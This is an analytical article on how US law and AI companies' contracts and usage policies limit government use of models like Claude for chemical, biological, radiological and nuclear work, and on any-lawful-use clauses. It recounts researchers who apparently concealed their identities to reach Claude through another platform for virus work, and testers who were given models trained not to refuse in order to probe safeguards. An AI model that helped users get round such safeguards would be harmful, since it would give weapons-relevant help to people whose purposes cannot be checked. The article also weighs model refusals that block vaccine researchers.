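The president's order of February 27 put much of Anthropic's nuclear work in doubt. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to "pause work" it funded that used Anthropic's models, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and sent the company stop-work orders. The instruction was broad enough to cover both scientists using Claude for research and experts testing it for dangerous knowledge. The court did not say which projects stopped.

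If the pause included the testing, the government gave up some of its protection. The NNSA had spent almost two years learning what Claude could reveal about nuclear weapons, and private customers would have kept using new versions of Claude whether or not the agency tested them.

On February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants and materials, denied a request to authorize a Claude model and replied that its use was "strictly prohibited". It later announced the same rule to the whole agency.

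Both agencies were carrying out the president's order, which came from the argument over autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Neither appears to have acted because Claude had mishandled nuclear information. In March, Lin blocked the president's order but delayed the injunction by seven days, so the NNSA's pause could have lasted about five weeks before the injunction took effect. In August, she ruled that the termination orders from the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were unlawful.

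The judge's March injunction restored the legal position from before the president's order, but it did not require the agencies to use Claude. They could still end the work by any lawful means available to them before the order. A nuclear laboratory that relies on one company's model can therefore lose access to it even when the two agree on every term.

### Access for vetted scientists and official testers

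The CDC negotiated its access after something had gone wrong. Companies have also set up standing programs that let scientists request looser safeguards before they need them.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it introduced a special access program that offered a less restricted version of the model for life-science research to trusted customers it had vetted. OpenAI named biodefense as one suitable field. A government laboratory working on vaccines would fit that description, although the program was not reserved for governments. Anthropic's counterpart, the Life Sciences Verification Program, lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards.

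A government laboratory can also request its own terms under the general exception clauses in the two companies' public policies. Being part of a government is not enough to qualify under either policy. The companies keep a good deal of discretion, and the policies set no fixed threshold that a laboratory could use to predict whether its request will succeed.

Official testers need models with even fewer safeguards than scientists do. If a model refuses every dangerous question, a tester learns that the refusals work but not what the model knows. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore give special access to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had let them test versions ranging from fully protected to unprotected. OpenAI said the UK institute had used models trained not to refuse to help test the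 company's safeguards against biological misuse, and had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

The testers have the widest access described here, but for the narrowest purpose, which is to report what they find so that the company can fix it. This access does not permit them to use the model's answers in a laboratory.

All these programs depend on the company knowing who is asking. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. In each of the five cases it described, the company suspected that the researchers had ties to a government or military in a country where it bans use of its products, had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both, according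 to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams. Anthropic would not say where any of the researchers were based.

In one case, the researchers tried to use Claude through another company's platform to complete a grant application for work on a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic said it blocked the attempts. Health agencies in many countries also apply for grants and study the same virus, so the subject alone could not show whether the work was defensive. That depended largely on who the researchers were, which is harder for Anthropic to establish when people use Claude through another company's platform. US agencies often use such platforms too, so an agency that wants looser safeguards may need the platform's operator to vouch for its scientists.

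## What does the law itself forbid a government to do with CBRN weapons?

When a contract permits any lawful use and contains no CBRN ban, the law is the only written limit on what an agency may ask a model to do, and that limit varies by weapon. The United States has promised by treaty never to develop biological or chemical weapons, and federal statutes make such work a crime. The government may lawfully design and keep nuclear weapons. No treaty specifically covers radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and the federal statute against making them exempts the government and its contractors.

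### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (1972), in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents or toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans them from developing, stockpiling or acquiring equipment designed to use these agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and from helping anyone else obtain such weapons.

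The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs according to their purpose and has no list of forbidden ones. A government may grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but not to load into a bomb. The quantity grown helps to show the purpose, since a vaccine test needs very little.

Members have few ways to check one another's purposes. They can consult, and a member that finds another has broken the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. But the convention has no inspectors, and the United States has a veto in the Council.

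Congress wrote the promise into criminal law with the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. Section 175 of the federal criminal code, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), applies to anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". It also applies to anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or any organization to do so. The maximum sentence is life in prison.

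The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, treats work as being for use as a weapon if it is for anything other than "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". Knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that those purposes do not reasonably justify is a lesser offense, punishable by up to ten years in prison. A prosecutor can bring this charge without proving that the suspect wanted a weapon.

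Unlike the statute, the convention does not include "bona fide research" in its list of purposes. Because the statute's list ends with "other peaceful purposes", the research presumably has to be peaceful too, but the phrase makes research slightly easier for a government lawyer to defend under the statute than under the convention.

Section 175 has no exception for government work, although two neighboring sections do. One restricts who may possess certain dangerous agents and does not apply to "duly authorized United States governmental activity". The other bans work with the smallpox virus except under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Congress wrote exceptions when it wanted them, so a government lawyer would have a weak argument that it aimed section 175 at terrorists and did not mean it to cover authorized federal programs. The argument is also weak because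 one of the act's stated purposes is to implement the convention, in which governments make promises about their own conduct.

### Chemical weapons

The first article of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, forbids members from ever developing, acquiring, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, or helping anyone else do so. The article, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Obligations*, also forbids "any military preparations" to use them. That last ban could cover some work with an AI model that involves no chemicals, such as planning where and when to release a nerve agent.

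Section 229 of the criminal code, in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* chapter, carries out the convention in US law. It forbids anyone to knowingly develop, produce, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to "assist or induce, in any way" another person to do so. An offender can go to prison for any term of years. If someone dies as a result, the sentence is death or life in prison.

Section 229 lets federal agencies keep, transfer or receive a chemical weapon only "pending destruction of the weapon". This exemption does not mention developing, producing or using one. Congress would not have needed the exemption if the section did not otherwise apply to agencies, so it is good evidence that Congress meant to forbid new government programs.

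As in the biological statute, the definition of a weapon depends on purpose. Under the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011), a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful activities such as medicine, farming and research; protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; certain military purposes; and law enforcement. A Pentagon laboratory can therefore make a small amount of a nerve agent to test gas masks.

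The statute's wording on military purposes is looser than the convention's. The convention allows a military purpose only if it has no connection with using chemical weapons and does not depend on a chemical's toxic properties as a method of warfare. The statute joins its two corresponding conditions with "or", so read literally, it would permit a military purpose that met just one of them. A court would probably read the statute in light of the convention, but a lawyer who wanted to approve a doubtful project might cite the "or".

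### Riot control agents

The convention has separate rules for riot control agents, such as tear gas and pepper spray. As quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Perilous Paths*, it defines a riot control agent as a chemical outside the treaty's lists of restricted substances that quickly irritates or disables people and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Members may use these agents for law enforcement, including domestic riot control, but not as a "method of warfare".

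The American rules for using riot control agents in war are older than the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a 1975 executive order, which the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* still prints, President Gerald Ford promised that the United States would not use these agents first in a war, except in "defensive military modes to save lives". The armed forces also need the president's approval in advance. The order's examples include controlling rioting prisoners of war and rescuing downed aircrews from remote areas. Controlling prisoners resembles police work, but a rescue might mean using tear gas against enemy troops closing in on a pilot, which is hard to distinguish from a method of warfare.

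The meaning of "law enforcement" is also open to argument. An article published by IDSA (2018), an Indian defense research institute, reported that no policymaking body of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, had addressed the term's scope. *Perilous Paths* describes concerns that law enforcement, counterinsurgency and low-level conflict could become hard to tell apart. A military force patrolling an occupied city may engage in all three in the same week.

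### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty on nuclear weapons, bars its members from acquiring them, except for five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which UN News' *Deadlock over disarmament ‘not acceptable’* (2024) lists as China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five may not give their weapons away and must negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, but the treaty sets no date by which they must stop designing or holding them. There is little sign of such a date, and UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) reports that the members' review conference failed to reach agreement in May.

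The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons outright, but the United States has not joined it. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on that treaty passed by 119 votes to 45, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). A resolution on the risks of putting AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the same record. Neither resolution binds the United States, and the one on AI does not address warhead design.

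US law makes the Department of Energy responsible for developing and producing nuclear weapons. The U.S. Code's ban on nuclear terrorism does not apply to a state's military forces "in the exercise of their official duties".

Radiological weapons have the fewest legal restrictions. In *Radiological weapons* (2023), the UN General Assembly called on all states not to use, develop or stockpile them, and described them as separate from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It urged the Conference on Disarmament, the 65-member body in Geneva that negotiates arms treaties, to start work in 2024 on a binding ban on their use. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons in 1969, and committees of the Conference worked on a treaty in the 1980s and early 1990s.

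States still have not produced a treaty banning radiological weapons. The Conference on Disarmament's *Agenda for the 2026 session* lists them under "new types of weapons of mass destruction", as earlier agendas did. Reaching Critical Will lists 63 texts from the UN General Assembly's 2025 disarmament session, and none has radiological weapons as its title. The general laws of war, such as the ban on attacking civilians, would still limit how a state could use such a weapon.

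Two American criminal laws on radiological and nuclear weapons do not cover work that the government lawfully authorizes. The U.S. Code's *Radiological dispersal devices* section makes it a crime to produce, possess or use a weapon designed to release dangerous radiation, punishable by at least 25 years in prison. But it exempts conduct "by or under the authority of the United States" and conduct under a contract with a federal agency. A related offense, in the U.S. Code's *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats*, applies only to people who act "without lawful authority". A company would probably commit neither crime if its model helped a federal agency with such a weapon under a contract.

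The published passages of the Pentagon's AI contracts do not mention radiological weapons, and there is no public sign that the department wants one. Still, of the four CBRN categories, this is the one where a company's ban forbids the most conduct that federal criminal law would allow.

### How the law and the company bans treat four requests

The public policies of Anthropic and OpenAI ban chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single group, although the law treats them separately. The table compares the policies with the law for requests from US agencies, assuming that no special exception applies.

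| Request | US law | Standard usage policy | Effect of an any-lawful-use clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead work at a weapons laboratory | Allows it if the government has authorized the work | Forbids it | Lifts the ban |
| Study of a pathogen threat for defense | Allows it if the purpose is protective and any agents fit that purpose | Generally allows it, but Anthropic forbids certain alterations of pathogens | Lifts the ban on alterations if the work is lawful |
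| Development of a chemical weapon | Forbids it | Forbids it | Leaves the ban in place through the law |
| Development of a riot control agent | Allows it for law enforcement, but not as a method of warfare | Probably forbids it under the general weapons ban | Allows the law enforcement work |

Removing the company's ban would make the largest contractual difference for the nuclear request. A scientist at Los Alamos may work on a warhead as part of an ordinary job, and without the ban nothing in the contract would stop the scientist from using the model for that work. Whether the model would answer depends on its training and filters.

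A company might be willing to help a government agency with a riot control agent. Police forces use tear gas legally, and a request to make it less harmful to people with asthma has little to do with mass casualties. A weapons ban written for the general public does not usually make such distinctions. But if the same agency wanted an agent for use in combat, it might ask the same chemistry questions while seeking something the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids.

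The pathogen study is the hardest of the four. Suppose a defense laboratory wants to know whether a hostile state could alter a virus to defeat an existing vaccine. It asks a model which changes would do this, so that it can watch for them. The law permits the question because its purpose is protective, but the answer would be just as useful to someone who intended to make the altered virus.

The statutes' second test, whether the type and quantity of an agent fit the purpose, is much less useful for judging an agency's use of an AI model than for judging a laboratory. An inspector who found tons of a bacterium in a small vaccine laboratory would have good reason to doubt the stated purpose. But a model's written answer has no quantity, and the same text can be used in a defensive program or an offensive one.

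### Do lawful-use clauses leave the biological and chemical bans intact?

An agency that asked a model to help design a nerve-agent shell would not be pursuing a "lawful purpose", so it would break the contract as well as the law. The company would also keep its right to refuse, because the chemical weapons statute forbids any person, including a corporation, to assist with such a weapon, and a contract cannot oblige a supplier to commit a crime.

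But the company would commit that crime only if it acted "knowingly". On classified networks, Anthropic cannot see what users type, and it is unclear how much OpenAI can see. A company that cannot see what users type is unlikely to stop a secret weapons program or to be guilty of assisting one.

A more serious objection is that the Pentagon's own lawyers would normally be the first to judge whether a project was protective, and they might do so in a classified memorandum that the supplier never saw. Toh and Ayoub found that even basic information about whether the military's AI systems comply with the laws of war is often hidden from Congress and the public. If the lawyers got it wrong, hardly anyone outside the department could object.

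The criminal statutes are of limited use to outsiders. The Justice Department, which prosecutes these offenses, answers to the same president as the Pentagon. The chemical weapons chapter lets "the United States" ask a court to stop a violation but does not give that power to a company or a private citizen. The convention provides for verification of certain listed chemicals, but an inspector checking a chemical plant will not see a laboratory's conversations with a model.

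An older law, in force since 1969, bars the Pentagon from spending money on testing or developing lethal chemical or biological agents outside the United States if the Secretary of State determines that this would violate international law. The Secretary must report each determination to the leaders of both houses of Congress. The decision therefore stays within the executive branch but outside the Pentagon. The law does not cover work inside the United States, where most Pentagon laboratories are.

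One argument for relying on the law is that its bans on biological and chemical weapons are much firmer than its rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that those rules have wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of them at will. Only Congress can repeal sections 175 and 229. A scientist who followed a bad legal memorandum would also risk a long prison sentence if a later administration rejected the memo's reasoning, although good-faith reliance on official advice might be a defense. That risk probably deters open violations well, but it is less effective against a project that drifts from defense toward offense, because nobody involved may ever decide to break the law.

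The law could still change. A member can leave the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but it must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council. If the United States left, section 175 would still apply unless Congress changed or repealed it. A president alone can rewrite Ford's order on the use of riot control agents in war, but the Chemical Weapons Convention would still ban using them as a method of warfare.

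A contract could protect its CBRN limits from later changes in the law by tying them to the law on the day of signing. OpenAI says its contract does this for "surveillance and autonomous weapons laws and policies", but does not mention weapons conventions or the criminal statutes that implement them. Astral Codex Ten quotes OpenAI's national security lead as saying that the company meant "all lawful use" to refer to the law at the time of the contract. That would cover CBRN weapons too, but it is not in the published contract language. Without a clause fixing the date, "lawful" most naturally means lawful on the day of use.

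### Should a company be able to refuse lawful work?

A company that accepts an any-lawful-use clause gives up its contractual right to object to work that the law allows. For CBRN weapons, this mainly means work on nuclear warheads and, in theory, radiological weapons. An engineer may object on moral grounds to a model being used for either, but the law does not support that objection once the company has signed.

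Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* argues that the Pentagon should have the final authority over lawful use. It says that a company's ethical commitments cannot replace public policy, and that decisions about surveillance and weapons belong to democratic institutions. This is persuasive for nuclear weapons, because Congress has funded the arsenal for decades and a software supplier has no special claim to decide whether the country should have one. The company can still decline to sell, and the government can then buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic.

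The argument is weaker for biological and chemical work, because the country has already decided, through treaties and criminal law, that it will not make these weapons. A company that refused a doubtful request would be questioning whether the project was really defensive, and its refusal would support that decision. The company might be wrong, since it would know less about the threat than the laboratory. But a second opinion from outside the chain of command has some value when the project would otherwise depend on a single judgment made in secret.

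The Tech Policy Press article also suggests that restrictions built into a model could supplement the Pentagon's own oversight, because redundant safety systems can make operations more reliable. Training a model to refuse to help with biological weapons would be a good example. The model would sometimes block a vaccine researcher, so the laboratory would need a quick way to get the refusal reviewed.

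### Governing military AI by contract

Legal writers began to examine these arrangements in 2026, mostly because of the Anthropic dispute. Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement law specialist at George Washington University, calls the American approach "regulation by contract". Her paper *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) describes it as flexible but "profoundly inadequate". The university's press notice, *The Pentagon’s AI Contracts* (2026), summarizes her view that contracts increasingly set rules for military AI that laws or regulations might have set.

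Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026), a post on an international criminal law blog, argues more broadly that the rules shaping the use of force come increasingly from procurement decisions and contracts, and less from treaties or customary international law.

This claim is wrong for biological and chemical weapons, which treaties and statutes ban in detail and the published contract passages don't cover. It fits nuclear warhead design better, because no law stops an authorized laboratory from using a commercial model for that work, so the two sides could agree on a limit only in a contract. It also fits surveillance and autonomous weapons, the subjects that prompted most of this writing. States are still debating new norms for military AI in general, as the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) notes.

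*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's January AI strategy, argues that any-lawful-use language shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. With CBRN weapons, this means the Pentagon has to notice when its own staff use a model for something illegal, and it may lack the people and tools to do so.

A short contract clause could give some of that responsibility back to the supplier without limiting any lawful work. It could prohibit using the model to develop biological or chemical weapons, as sections 175 and 229 define them on the date of signing, and let the company end the agreement if the government violates the ban. The Pentagon could not object that the clause went beyond existing law, which was its main complaint about Anthropic's terms. It might still dislike the fixed date, or the prospect of a supplier questioning a classified program. The clause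 would not cover nuclear weapons, so the company would have to raise them separately and would probably have to concede the point.
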